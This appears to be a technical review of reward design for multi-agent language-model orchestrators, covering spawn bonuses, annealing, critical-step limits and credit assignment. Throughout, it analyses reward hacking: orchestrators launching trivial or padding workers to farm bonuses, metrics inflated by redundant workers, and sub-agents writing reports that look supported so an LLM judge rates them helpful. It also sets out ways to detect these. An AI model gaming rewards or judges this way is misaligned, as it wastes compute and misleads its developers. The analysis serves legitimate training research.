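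The published training objective in *Kimi K2.5* subtracts only the group mean, so its bonuses keep their intended size relative to the task reward, even on prompts where every attempt succeeds.

### Fading the weights

*Kimi K2.5* also anneals both weights, reducing them to zero over the course of training, so that the final model optimises only for the task. By the end, the orchestrator should delegate only when that improves the result.

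In the running example without a cap or correctness condition, lowering both weights together gives these totals:

| Weight of each bonus | 20 trivial workers | Useful split | Useful split plus 16 trivial workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.200 | 0.985 | 1.285 |
| 0.20 | 1.000 | 0.890 | 1.090 |
| 0.10 | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.895 |
| 0.05 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.798 |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The useful split earns more reward than the trivial workers once the weights fall below about 0.095. If the developers lower the weights steadily over 1,000 updates, this happens after about 680. Until then, the orchestrator gets more reward for spawning trivial workers, which leaves only the last third of training to correct this behavior.

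Training may not break the habit of launching trivial workers, because an orchestrator that almost always does this will rarely produce a useful split to compare them with. Serial collapse can persist for the same reason, since an orchestrator that almost always works alone also rarely produces a useful split.

Padding can also persist because annealing removes the reward for it without penalizing it. The useful split with 16 trivial workers earns more than the useful split alone at every positive weight, and the same when the weights reach zero. The limit on critical steps in *Kimi K2.5* wouldn't penalize the extra workers either, provided that they finish before the slowest useful one. The Kimi Team's general training method includes a reward for using fewer tokens, which could discourage padding if it counts the sub-agents' tokens, but *Kimi K2.5* does not specify whether it does.

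The opposite risk is that the orchestrator goes back to working alone. Zhang lists this as a possible failure as the bonuses decay, and recommends lowering them in stages. In the example, an orchestrator whose useful split still succeeds only 50% of the time needs weights above about 0.105 to prefer splitting to working alone. If the weights drop below that too soon, even gradually, training will favour working alone, which succeeds 60% of the time.

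An orchestrator that spawned trivial workers to earn the bonuses could also end up here. It was already doing the whole task itself, so once the bonuses are gone it can drop the workers without losing any reward. Training would then have stopped it from farming bonuses without teaching it to delegate.

There is little direct evidence about how often either risk occurs. Parallel-R1 abruptly removed the bonus partway through training, and at least some of the habit then faded without harm. But its model was small and reasoned about maths, and a large orchestrator with a gradual schedule might behave differently.

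*Kimi K2.5* doesn't give its schedule. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to May 2026, found no principled schedule for such bonuses. Developers set the weights by hand, and none of the surveyed methods adjusted them automatically during training. Zhang suggests basing the schedule on a measurable sign of progress rather than on the number of training steps.

In the example, the weights can safely reach zero once the useful split succeeds more often than working alone. Developers could check for this by comparing the success rates of attempts with and without sub-agents on similar tasks. They would have to make sure the model kept producing both kinds, perhaps by disabling sub-agents in some attempts.

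*Kimi K2.5* already uses a rule of this kind for a different purpose. Its Toggle method alternates between training phases with and without a limit on answer length. In the phases with a limit, it applies to a problem only if the model's average accuracy on that problem is above a threshold. The paper reports that Toggle shortened an earlier model's output by 25% to 30% with a negligible effect on performance. A similar rule could keep the delegation bonus on tasks where the orchestrator still delegates badly and remove it elsewhere.

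Zhang's further claim, that the orchestrator will later exploit any bonus that encourages delegation early on, seems too strong. In the earlier table, a bonus with a correctness condition and a cap of 0.25 makes early delegation worthwhile and still ranks the useful split above the trivial workers at the end of training. The greater danger is that the orchestrator gets stuck spawning trivial workers before then. Annealing doesn't remove that danger, because the weights are highest when the orchestrator is least skilled.

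### Separate incentives in Parason

Developers can also replace a single parallelism bonus with separate ones for different kinds of parallel work. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds in mathematical reasoning. In subtask parallelism, each thread solves a part of the problem needed for the final answer, such as one of two distances in a geometry problem. In trial parallelism, the threads try competing approaches, and the model can see all their results when it continues.

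The distinction matters because trial threads can look like duplicated work, since several work on the same question and most may fail. A rule against overlap could therefore suppress a useful way of solving hard problems. Zhang and colleagues examined the reasoning of nine models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. For every model, trial steps made up more than half of the work that could run in parallel.

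Their reward gives −1 for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns

1 + 2 × (β_subtask × z_subtask + β_trial × z_trial − α × z_latency + min(ρ × η, cap))

The terms z_subtask and z_trial measure how many standard deviations a solution's share of tokens in each kind of thread lies above or below the mean. The term z_latency does the same for the length of the longest path, so α sets a penalty for slow solutions. The final term is the capped bonus from ThreadWeaver.

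Standardising each term separately amplifies small differences, as in the four-attempt example, but the β weights limit their effect. In a group of eight attempts, no value can lie more than about 2.65 standard deviations from the mean. With a β of 0.1 and the other terms at zero, a correct answer therefore receives a reward between about 0.47 and 1.53, well above the −1 for a wrong one. Dividing the combined reward by its standard deviation would remove this limit in groups where every answer is correct.

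The two incentives still reward the form of the reasoning. The model labels each thread as a subtask or a trial, so it could earn more by moving ordinary reasoning into labelled threads. The correctness condition prevents wrong answers from earning anything this way, but it doesn't require the threads to be useful.

Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models with different reward weights. The figures below are averages over three maths benchmarks, and the ratio is total tokens divided by tokens on the longest path.

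| Training | Solutions with parallel threads | Ratio | Longest path | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.3% | 1.27 | 14,100 | 78.3% |
| Trial weight 0.1, no latency penalty | 98.8% | 1.71 | 15,700 | 80.4% |
| Trial weight 0.1, latency penalty | 95.3% | 1.72 | 14,500 | 80.3% |
| Subtask weight 0.1, no latency penalty | 89.6% | 1.73 | 15,400 | 80.1% |
| Subtask weight 0.1, latency penalty | 96.5% | 1.74 | 14,300 | 78.0% |
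| Trial weight 0.025, latency penalty | 62.3% | 1.46 | 13,200 | 79.4% |

With a trial weight of 0.1 and no latency penalty, nearly every solution used parallel threads and the ratio rose from 1.27 to 1.71. Yet the longest path grew by 11%, so the model took longer to answer than before. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, and the extra threads may have contributed. However, reinforcement learning on maths problems could have produced the same gain without either incentive, and the comparison includes no model trained that way.

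For full-length solutions, the longest path grew with a subtask weight of 0.1, with or without a latency penalty, so the table does not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that subtask rewards reduce latency. Their case is stronger when the longest path is limited to 2,048 tokens. Under that limit, the model with a subtask weight of 0.1 and no latency penalty solved 34.7% of AIME24 problems, compared with 16.8% for the model that had only seen worked examples, so some of its parallel threads must have done useful work.

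The last row of the table is the most informative for setting a bonus. With a small trial weight and a latency penalty, the model used parallel threads in fewer solutions than it had before reinforcement learning, but it was slightly more accurate and its longest path was 6% shorter.

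## Measuring time saved instead of workers launched

Caps and fading weights limit the reward an orchestrator can get for launching workers. Another approach is to measure how much sooner the task gets done, regardless of the number of workers. *Kimi K2.5* does this by counting critical steps, the steps on the longest chain that must run in sequence.

### Critical steps

The formula in *Kimi K2.5* divides a rollout into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either calls a tool itself or launches sub-agents that run in parallel. A stage with sub-agents ends when the slowest one finishes.

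critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest sub-agent's steps)

The orchestrator usually takes one step per stage, and the second term is zero when it launches no sub-agents.

Suppose a task needs one orchestrator step followed by 40 steps of research. An agent working alone takes 41 steps. If the orchestrator uses its step to launch 4 workers that take 10 steps each, the task takes 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps. If one worker gets 25 steps and the other three get 5 each, it takes 1 + 25 = 26.

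The Kimi Team limits critical steps rather than total steps in training and evaluation. With a hypothetical limit of 15 critical steps, only the even split can finish the job, so it is the most likely to earn the task reward. A limit on total steps would not favor the even split, because the job takes 41 steps however the orchestrator divides it.

| Strategy | Workers | Total steps | Critical steps | Total / critical |
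|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0 | 41 | 41 | 1.00 |
| Uneven split | 4 | 41 | 26 | 1.58 |
| Even split | 4 | 41 | 11 | 3.73 |
| Even split plus 16 useless one-step workers | 20 | 57 | 11 | 5.18 |
| Even split plus 16 useless ten-step workers | 20 | 201 | 11 | 18.27 |

Adding useless workers to the even split leaves critical steps at 11, so they neither help nor hinder the orchestrator under the limit. *Kimi K2.5* accurately describes such workers as bringing "little benefit". Zhang's stronger claim, that critical steps penalise pseudo-parallelism, is true only in some cases. For example, a useless worker that takes 12 steps would raise the total to 13, and launching the 16 one-step workers in a separate stage would add 2.

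The limit also leaves the spawn reward in place, so in the running example each extra worker still earns the orchestrator 0.015 while that reward is at full weight.

Duplicating work doesn't help under the limit either, but splitting it into very small sub-tasks can. In the table of 40 companies, using one worker per fact instead of one per company cuts critical steps from 9 to 5, so this plan does better under the limit despite the extra work. That extra work may be worthwhile only if the user is in a hurry.

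### The speedup ratio rewards padding

The speedup ratio, in the last column of the table, rises from 3.73 to 5.18 when the orchestrator adds 16 one-step workers, although the task finishes no sooner. Useless workers that run longer raise it further. Rewarding this ratio would therefore encourage padding, just as ThreadWeaver's related bonus can encourage redundant threads.

The ratio is flawed because its numerator counts the work the agents did rather than the work the task required. Wu and colleagues warn that redundant sub-agents can inflate it, and they use it only for evaluation, alongside answer quality, critical steps and total tokens.

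A fixed baseline would remove the inflation. If developers first measured how many steps a single agent needs, the even split would score 41 / 11 = 3.73 with or without the useless workers. But this requires extra rollouts for every prompt, and it gives no clear baseline on tasks a single agent can't finish, which may be where delegation matters most.

Developers could also reward a low number of critical steps directly. They would then have to require a correct answer, because an orchestrator that stops after one step without solving the task has the lowest count.

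### What step counts leave out

Two runs with the same number of critical steps can take very different amounts of time, because a step can be a two-second search or a one-minute test of a program. If four workers run in parallel for 10 steps each, they finish in about 20 seconds when every step is a search, but take 10 minutes when one worker runs the program test at every step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their step-based measures also leave out communication overhead and competition for computing resources.

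Useless workers can slow a run through queueing even when the number of critical steps stays the same. Suppose the hardware can run only 4 workers at a time. The even split still takes 1 + 10 = 11 rounds. Adding 16 one-step workers brings the total to 56 worker steps, which take at least 14 rounds, or 15 with the orchestrator's step. The critical-step formula still gives 11.

Step counts also leave out how many tokens the agents use. Li and colleagues ran Codex on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of small software repairs. It solved 71% of them both with and without sub-agents. Switching sub-agents on raised its average time only from 4.5 to 5.1 minutes, but its token use rose from 1.34 million to 3.37 million, so a developer who measured only time would have missed most of the waste.

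### Charging for total work

Penalizing the orchestrator for using workers or tokens would discourage waste. The following calculation is a theoretical illustration of how this might work, not a measured result.

In the running example, once the auxiliary rewards have faded to zero, the useful split scores the same with or without 16 trivial workers. A penalty for each worker makes the split score higher without them.

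| Strategy | No charge | Charge of 0.005 per worker | Charge of 0.03 per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Useful split, 4 workers | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Useful split plus 16 trivial workers | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Above 0.025 per worker, the penalty exceeds the benefit of the useful split, and the orchestrator goes back to working alone. The right penalty also depends on the task. If four workers raise the success rate by only 2 percentage points, any penalty above 0.005 per worker outweighs that gain.

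Early in training, a per-worker penalty offsets the spawn reward. If both are 0.015, they cancel out, and the orchestrator loses its incentive to explore delegation. It makes sense to introduce the penalty as the bonuses fade, once the orchestrator can split tasks well.

Penalizing steps instead of workers is fairer to an efficient split. In the 41-step example, the even split gets the same penalty as working alone, while the 16 one-step workers add 16 steps. But real splits usually repeat some work, because each worker has to read its instructions and find its own sources. A high penalty per step would therefore still favour working alone.

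Token counts are closer to the real cost, but developers must decide which tokens to count. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context and the model rereads the whole context every time, a single agent reads 820,000 tokens over 40 steps. Four workers with separate contexts, taking 10 steps each, read 220,000 in total. A penalty on every token the model reads could therefore encourage delegation, whereas a penalty on only the tokens it writes would not.

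A fixed budget for total tokens is simpler, but it discourages waste only when the rollout approaches the limit. If the budget is too tight, briefing several workers may leave too few tokens for the task, and working alone becomes the safer choice.

### SwarmBench: concurrency and time

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that run more workers at once also save more time. Its 400 problems fall into eight categories, including downloading files, finding the causes of software failures, writing long texts and filling in tables from the web. Ten models took turns as orchestrator. They couldn't use tools or answer by themselves, so they had to delegate to workers from a shared pool of six cheaper models.

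The study uses two measures of parallelism. The parallelism rate is the average number of workers running at the same time, counting only periods when at least one is running. The parallelism gain is

(total time of all model calls + total time of all tool calls) / actual running time

A gain near 1 means that the agents worked almost entirely in sequence.

| Orchestrator | Parallelism rate | Parallelism gain | Average score on the eight tasks |
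|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Highest of the ten | No higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Slightly below Kimi K2.5 | At least as high as Kimi K2.5 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Moderate | Highest of the ten | 38.6 |

The model with the most concurrent workers therefore did not get the largest gain. Gao and colleagues conclude that the structure of delegation matters more than the number of workers, and that good orchestrators avoid waiting and repeated work.

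A simpler explanation for at least some of the difference may be that the formula for the rate leaves out periods without workers, while the formula for the gain covers the whole run. Suppose two orchestrators waste no work. One keeps 10 workers busy for 20% of a run and works alone for the rest, so its rate is 10 but its gain is only 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. The other keeps 4 workers busy for 90% of the run, so its rate is only 4 but its gain is higher, at 0.1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7.

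The gain has the same flaw as the speedup ratio. Redundant workers raise the gain because its numerator includes every call the agents made. So Gemini 3 Flash's high gain does not show that it finished sooner than a single agent would have.

Kimi K2.5, whose developers trained it with a spawn reward, had the highest concurrency but ranked ninth of ten on average score. This would fit a habit of launching too many workers that persisted after the reward ended, but the benchmark can't confirm it because it doesn't count useless workers. Qwen3.5-397B also had a very high parallelism rate and scored 40.6, so high concurrency doesn't always go with poor results. The unfamiliar software may also have hurt Kimi K2.5, since Li and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can adapt a model to the particular tools it trained with.

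Gao and colleagues also tested whether sub-agents help only because they spend more. They gave a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent the same average budget as a team led by that model and let it keep revising its answers. On long-text generation, the extra budget raised the single agent's score from 26.2 to 31.3, but the team scored 40.5. The team also scored higher on two of the other three tasks tested. Extra spending therefore doesn't fully explain the team's advantage, although the team could also use other models as workers.

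### Sub-agents in repository construction

When agents build whole programs, sub-agents lose most of their advantage at equal cost. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared Codex working alone with Codex allowed to use up to 20 sub-agents at once, on 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo provides a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench also provides a working copy of the program, which the agent can run to compare results. The score is the share of hidden tests that the finished code passes.

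| Benchmark and model | Score alone | Score with sub-agents | Cost compared with working alone | Minutes alone | Minutes with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times | 26.6 | 19.3 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times | 18.0 | 24.0 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times | 60.8 | 52.4 |

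Sub-agents raised the average score in every comparison, but the gains are small and uncertain. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a single task accounts for 2.5 of the 4.7 points gained. When the workers used a cheaper model, however, the team scored below the single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more.

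Whether parallel work saved time depended partly on how the tests worked. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so modules written in parallel can pass early. After five minutes, the teams had passed 47.2% of tests, compared with 16.9% for the single agents. The teams had no early lead on ProgramBench, because its tests run the whole program and none pass until someone has written the file that connects the modules.

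Lyu and colleagues found that one reason sub-agents helped most on hard ProgramBench tasks was that single agents stopped checking their work too soon. On 16 hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.4% alone. Adding sub-agents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. Giving the single agent a one-sentence instruction to examine the working copy first raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks its work for longer without being told, sub-agents added 2.8 points.

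The other two reasons involve long sessions. A single agent with a long history tended to keep reworking the same code, and restarting it with an empty context sped up its early progress. Sub-agents already start with an empty context. They also divided the code into more modules. On a task called delta, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all 7,728 lines in one file when it worked alone, while the team wrote 22 files. The team scored clearly higher on delta even at equal cost.

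On solar, another long task, the team finished 20.4 points behind the single agent. Most of the tests it lost were ones it had never passed, but the lead agent also added an error check that rejected valid programs. On a third task, a Lua interpreter, the team gave each standard library to a different worker. Two libraries needed access to the core program's record of active function calls, and no agent provided it. The long runs cover only a few selected tasks, so they are better evidence for how sub-agents can help or hurt than for how often they do.

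Using sub-agents that do real work is not spurious parallelism, even if it costs three times as much for a few extra points. But a training reward that measured only time would miss most of this cost. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol took almost exactly as long with sub-agents as without them.

### Over-delegation without a spawn reward

Launching too many sub-agents doesn't prove that a model learned to game a reward. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes early agents that launched 50 sub-agents for simple queries. Vague assignments also led to duplicated work. When the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

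Anthropic attributes the excess to agents' difficulty in judging how much effort a task needs, and does not mention a spawn reward. Its developers responded mainly by changing the prompts. The new prompts specified one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, 2 to 4 sub-agents for a direct comparison, and more than 10 sub-agents with clearly separate responsibilities for complex research.

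Over-delegation of this kind happens when an orchestrator misjudges how many workers a task needs, and better instructions may fix it. Reward farming can look identical in a transcript, but an orchestrator trained on a faulty reward may learn to ignore such instructions, so its developers also need to fix the reward.

Over-delegation wastes tokens and can cause delays, even when it produces good answers. According to Anthropic, its agents used about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. The lead agent also waited for every sub-agent in a group to finish, so one slow search could hold up the whole system.

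Newer products still delegate when it doesn't help. Li and colleagues found that turning on sub-agents reduced the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 83% to 59% for Claude Code and from 77% to 59% for Kimi Code. These repairs usually need a small change in one place, so there is little to divide among sub-agents.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes Claude as getting better at choosing when to delegate to a sub-agent with a fresh context. With Claude Opus 4.6, sub-agents improved BrowseComp results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. In a small replication by Lyu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 launched 4 to 13 sub-agents on four ProgramBench tasks and no more than two on the other six. But it delegated on every NL2Repo task without improving its average score.

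Software can also restrict where an agent delegates. Yuan and colleagues represent an agent's run as a graph of steps that depend on one another, and look for bridges, which are single connections whose removal would split the graph into independent parts. Their method, SAIGE, predicts where these bridges will be and launches sub-agents only there. They found that allowing more agents, or letting sub-agents launch their own, did not reliably help.

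### Detecting spurious parallelism during training

The most direct test for spurious parallelism is to score the task again without some of the workers' reports. Developers could save a rollout just before the orchestrator reads the reports, withhold some of them, and let the orchestrator finish. In the running example, the success rate would stay at 70% without the reports from the 16 trivial workers, but would fall without those from the 4 useful ones, perhaps to the 60% that an orchestrator achieves alone.

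The test needs many repeats because the orchestrator may succeed or fail by chance. Developers need about 350 independent attempts with the reports and 350 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 70% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. They could spread these attempts over many prompts and run the test only at intervals during training.

They should also remove workers in groups. If two workers find the same fact, removing only one of them changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would make both look useless, even though removing both may ruin the answer.

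Removing workers' reports does not measure the time workers save, because the orchestrator might do the missing work itself and reach the same answer later. Developers should record critical steps and total tokens as well as the score. They should also compare the full team with a single agent given the same amount of compute, since extra compute can improve results even when the task is not usefully divided.

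Measurements that take less compute can run throughout training. Idle workers make few or no tool calls, and duplicated workers open the same pages and return the same values. When an orchestrator cuts a task into needlessly small pieces, total steps rise much faster than critical steps fall. Plotting these figures beside the task reward, without the auxiliary rewards, would show whether additional workers improved results.

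In coding tasks, developers can trace how much of the final program each worker wrote. Lyu and colleagues credit each line to the last agent that added it. A worker whose code never reaches the final version may have been useless, or it may have found a bug or ruled out a bad approach. Li and colleagues count independent checking and exploring alternatives among the real benefits of sub-agents.

A language model can help review the assignments themselves. Gao and colleagues used one to score orchestrators on how well they divided tasks, delegated them and combined the results. The correlation between its scores and a human's was 0.68 to 0.79, which is high enough to find suspicious rollouts but too low to settle individual cases.

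None of these measurements alone can show that the spawn reward caused the problem. To test this, developers could copy the model partway through training, then continue training one copy with the spawn reward and the other without it. If the copy without the reward launches fewer workers and performs just as well in the same time, the reward was encouraging launches that the task didn't need.

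## Rewarding useful contributions or only the final result

Withholding a worker's report shows whether the orchestrator needed it. A completion reward includes no such test and is given for a finished sub-task even if the final result would have been just as good without that sub-task, so 20 workers that name capitals can get the full reward. Some researchers have tried to credit useful contributions instead, while others reward little besides the final result.

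### What a finished rollout leaves out

A worker's contribution is a difference between two expected scores:

contribution = expected score with the worker − expected score without the worker

In the running example, each of the 16 trivial workers contributes nothing, because the team succeeds 70% of the time with or without it. But a finished rollout either includes a given worker or doesn't, so developers have to estimate what would have happened in the other case.

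Averages from ordinary training can make delegation look harmful when it helps. Suppose an orchestrator works alone on easy prompts and succeeds 90% of the time. On hard prompts it delegates and succeeds 40% of the time, where working alone would have given 30%. Delegation adds 10 points on the hard prompts, but attempts with workers look 50 points worse than attempts without them. Zhang makes the general point that comparing attempts that launched workers with attempts that didn't mixes different situations. Comparing attempts at the same prompt solves this problem for launches at the very start, but not for later ones, because the orchestrator may call for help only after its own search has failed.

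A decision not to launch a worker is the hardest to credit. When the orchestrator does launch one, developers can test the worker's contribution by removing its report and letting the orchestrator finish without it. To test a decision not to launch, someone has to write an assignment and run the worker, and the result will depend on how good that assignment is.

The two tests also take different amounts of compute. Suppose an orchestrator takes 1 step to launch 4 workers, each worker takes 10 steps, and the orchestrator takes 5 more steps to combine the reports, for a total of 46 steps. Withholding each report in turn repeats only the last 5 steps each time, which adds 20 steps in total. Testing the same launch in a rollout that lacked it adds about 45 steps, almost as many as a whole new rollout.

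Removing one report at a time also makes workers that found the same fact look useless. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging a worker's added value over every order in which the workers could have joined the team. If either of two duplicate reports would raise the success rate from 60% to 70%, each worker gets 5 points. A third copy would cut each share to 3.3 points and leave the total at 10, so adding duplicates doesn't increase the total reward. Calculating the exact value requires the success rate for every combination of workers, which means 16 combinations for 4 workers and more than a million for 20.

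The workers' Shapley values always add up to the team's success rate minus the success rate without any workers. If the orchestrator launches its workers at the start, the success rate without workers is the same for every attempt at a prompt, so subtracting the group mean cancels it. Rewarding the orchestrator for its team's total contribution is then equivalent to rewarding it for the final result. Measuring contributions changes training only if the update treats individual workers or decisions differently.

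Hindsight can also make useful workers look useless. Wu and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked for the number of extras (runs not credited to a batter) in a 1980s cricket match that met several conditions. The orchestrator picked five candidate matches and sent a worker to check each one. Four reports ruled out their match, and the fifth led to the answer, 34. Without any one of those four reports, the orchestrator would probably still have answered 34, so those workers would look useless in a withholding test. But nobody could have known beforehand which match would fit. To value the decision to check all five, developers need results from many attempts from the same point, not just one set of reports.

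Decisions also depend on one another, because a new worker helps only if a later call may read its output (Liu and Xiong, 2026, *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*). Suppose a worker's report raises the success rate from 60% to 70% when the orchestrator uses it, but the orchestrator uses it in only 5% of attempts, and each launch subtracts 0.01 from the reward. A launch then adds 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 on average, which is less than the penalty. Training therefore discourages launches, even though always launching a worker and reading its report would score 0.69, compared with 0.60 for never launching one.

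Liu and Xiong's method, IAPO, adds a term for every pair of orchestrator decisions and accepts an update only if fresh rollouts indicate, with high confidence, that it helps. They prove that ignoring interactions between decisions can lose half of the attainable gain. Removing the pair term lowered accuracy by 7 to 17 points on two coding benchmarks. The reward is the task reward minus a penalty for each call, with no bonus for spawning.

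### LEAD-RL: sharing out credit for the final answer

LEAD-RL, which Wu and colleagues at Ant Group and three universities published in November 2026, avoids re-running anything. A language model judges each sub-agent's report, and the judgement determines how much of the team's credit or blame that sub-agent receives. One model plays both the orchestrator and the sub-agents, and training updates it in both roles:

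1. The model attempts each question four times, with up to 16 sub-agents per attempt.
2. A correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. There is no reward for delegation, speed or finished sub-tasks.
3. The software converts these rewards into advantages, and the orchestrator's text receives its attempt's advantage unchanged.
4. The judge labels every sub-agent report helpful, neutral or harmful.
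5. A gate uses the label to decide whether the sub-agent inherits the team's advantage.

If two of the four attempts succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the gate produces these values:

| Label | Team answered correctly | Team answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

A good report from a failed team therefore receives neither a penalty nor a reward. A misleading report receives no reward when the orchestrator succeeds despite it.

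The software then scales each sub-agent's advantage:

sub-agent advantage = w / m × gated advantage

Here m is the number of sub-agents in the attempt with a nonzero gated advantage, and w falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training. At w = 0.4, each helpful worker on a successful team receives 0.1 if there are four of them and 0.025 if there are 16. The total is 0.4 in both cases, so an attempt doesn't get a bigger update just because it had more workers.

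Wu and colleagues compared LEAD-RL with two simpler ways of using the same reward. All three started from a model trained on supervised examples.

| Training | BrowseComp accuracy | Critical steps per question | Speedup ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start only | 72.50% | 403 | 1.35 |
| Orchestrator only, sub-agents frozen | 70.39% | 422 | 1.42 |
| Both roles, shared credit | 71.00% | 323 | 1.39 |
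| LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 244 | 1.71 |

The accuracy gain over the supervised start is about one point, or roughly a dozen questions, and there is only one figure per version. The LEAD-RL run also has 60 recorded updates, against 35 and 34 for the other two, so there were more checkpoints to choose from. The saving in critical steps is much larger, at 39%. Padding doesn't seem to explain the higher speedup ratio, because total work also fell. Multiplying the average ratio by the average critical steps gives a rough total of 418 steps for LEAD-RL and 545 for the supervised start.

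All three versions rewarded only the final answer, yet two lost accuracy and one gained a little. Leaving out auxiliary rewards therefore doesn't guarantee good delegation, and how the update distributes credit matters too. The comparison doesn't show whether a spawn or completion reward would have done better, because Wu and colleagues tested neither. They also don't report how many sub-agents each version launched.

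The reward also doesn't discourage waste that leaves the answer unchanged. After about 50 updates, the number of critical steps in LEAD-RL began to grow faster without a lasting increase in the share of correct answers. Wu and colleagues recommend choosing a checkpoint by both accuracy and critical steps instead of taking the last one.

### The judge as a new target

Wu and colleagues stress that the labels only determine how credit is distributed and never change the team's reward. The labels can still influence what the sub-agents learn. When half the attempts at a question succeed, a sub-agent whose reports are always labelled helpful receives +1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of +0.5 before scaling. Reports always labelled neutral average 0, and those always labelled harmful average −0.5. Training therefore favours reports the judge considers helpful, even if they have no effect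 on the answer. This effect disappears when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because the advantages are then zero.

A sub-agent could exploit this by learning to write reports that look well supported. Several safeguards make that harder:

- The judge sees extracts from what the sub-agent's tools returned, so a worker can't simply invent a source.
- It doesn't see the orchestrator's final response or whether the team succeeded, so it can't just call every report from a winning team helpful.
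- A report that states the correct answer without support is neutral.
- "Harmful" requires a materially misleading claim, so an honest failed search is neutral.
- The software changes helpful and harmful labels to neutral when the judge's stated confidence is below 0.8.

The judge receives at most 8,000 characters of evidence, which may leave out the passage that supports or contradicts a claim. Its confidence is its own estimate, which Wu and colleagues don't treat as a calibrated probability. They also don't report how often its labels match a human's. LEAD-RL raised the share of helpful reports from 27.1% to 31.5% and cut the harmful share from 12.9% to 9.9%, but the judge that supplied the training labels also produced these figures. The fall in critical steps is better evidence of improvement because it doesn't depend on the labels.

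LEAD-RL is particularly weak against duplicated work. The judge's instructions classify duplicates as neutral, but each request contains at most two reports, so the judge usually can't detect that a third worker found the same thing. Even a correct neutral label doesn't discourage duplication, because a neutral worker on a successful team keeps its positive advantage. The orchestrator, which assigned the work, receives the full team advantage whatever the labels are. Unlike a spawn reward, LEAD-RL doesn't reward duplication itself, but it doesn't penalise it either.

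### COLLATOR: changing one part of a plan

Re-running gives more direct evidence than a judge's opinion. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, trained an orchestrator that writes a complete plan before any worker starts. The plan lists the agents and gives each one a duty, a small, medium or large worker model, and the earlier outputs it may read. During training, the software makes one of three edits to a plan:

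- It deletes one of the earlier outputs that an agent reads.
- It replaces an agent's specific duty with a generic one.
- It gives an agent the next smaller model.

The software then runs the edited plan and subtracts its reward from the original's. If the original scored higher, the update makes the original wording of that one field more likely relative to the edited wording. If the edited plan scored higher, the update does the reverse. This comparison doesn't directly update the rest of the plan's text, although ordinary reinforcement learning still updates the whole plan.

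The reward combines success with a bonus for using few tokens and penalties for each agent, each connection between agents and the depth of the plan, so a useless worker lowers it. But none of the edits removes a whole worker, so the comparison doesn't directly measure whether the worker was needed. Deleting a connection comes closest to this. If only one other agent reads a worker's output, deleting that connection leaves the worker running with no effect on the answer.

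One comparison is weak evidence of which plan is better. Suppose the original plan succeeds 70% of the time and the edited one 60%, with independent outcomes. If only success counts, the original wins 28% of the time, the edited plan wins 18% of the time, and they tie otherwise. Training can still use such noisy results because it averages over many of them. Reusing stored outputs from workers that the edit doesn't affect also removes some of the noise.

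Chen and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning from the same supervised start:

| Benchmark | Accuracy without edits | Accuracy with edits | Change in worker tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 83.08% | 84.32% | −15.5% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 93.40% | 94.32% | −10.2% |
| AQuA, algebra | 85.43% | 86.22% | −31.7% |

The accuracy gains are small, amounting to two of the 254 questions on AQuA. The token savings are more persuasive because they are larger and appear on all three benchmarks. Training used 21.6% more tokens, an increase kept modest by the stored outputs. The weight of the comparison also needs to be chosen carefully, since doubling it from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered accuracy on MMLU to 78.38%, below the version without edits.

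These tasks are short questions that a single model can often answer. Re-running part of a plan takes far more compute when each worker browses the web for dozens of steps. Chen and colleagues leave long tasks with tools for future work.

### E³-Orch: branching from the same point

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*, come closer to the comparison that Zhang says ordinary rollouts can't provide. Their orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, or milestone, and plans sub-tasks for it. Workers run the sub-tasks, in parallel when they are independent, and the orchestrator uses the results to choose the next milestone. In training, the software returns to one of these decisions, keeps everything before it, lets the orchestrator choose again, and then runs the rest of the task. With the published settings, two initial attempts can grow into as many as 18.

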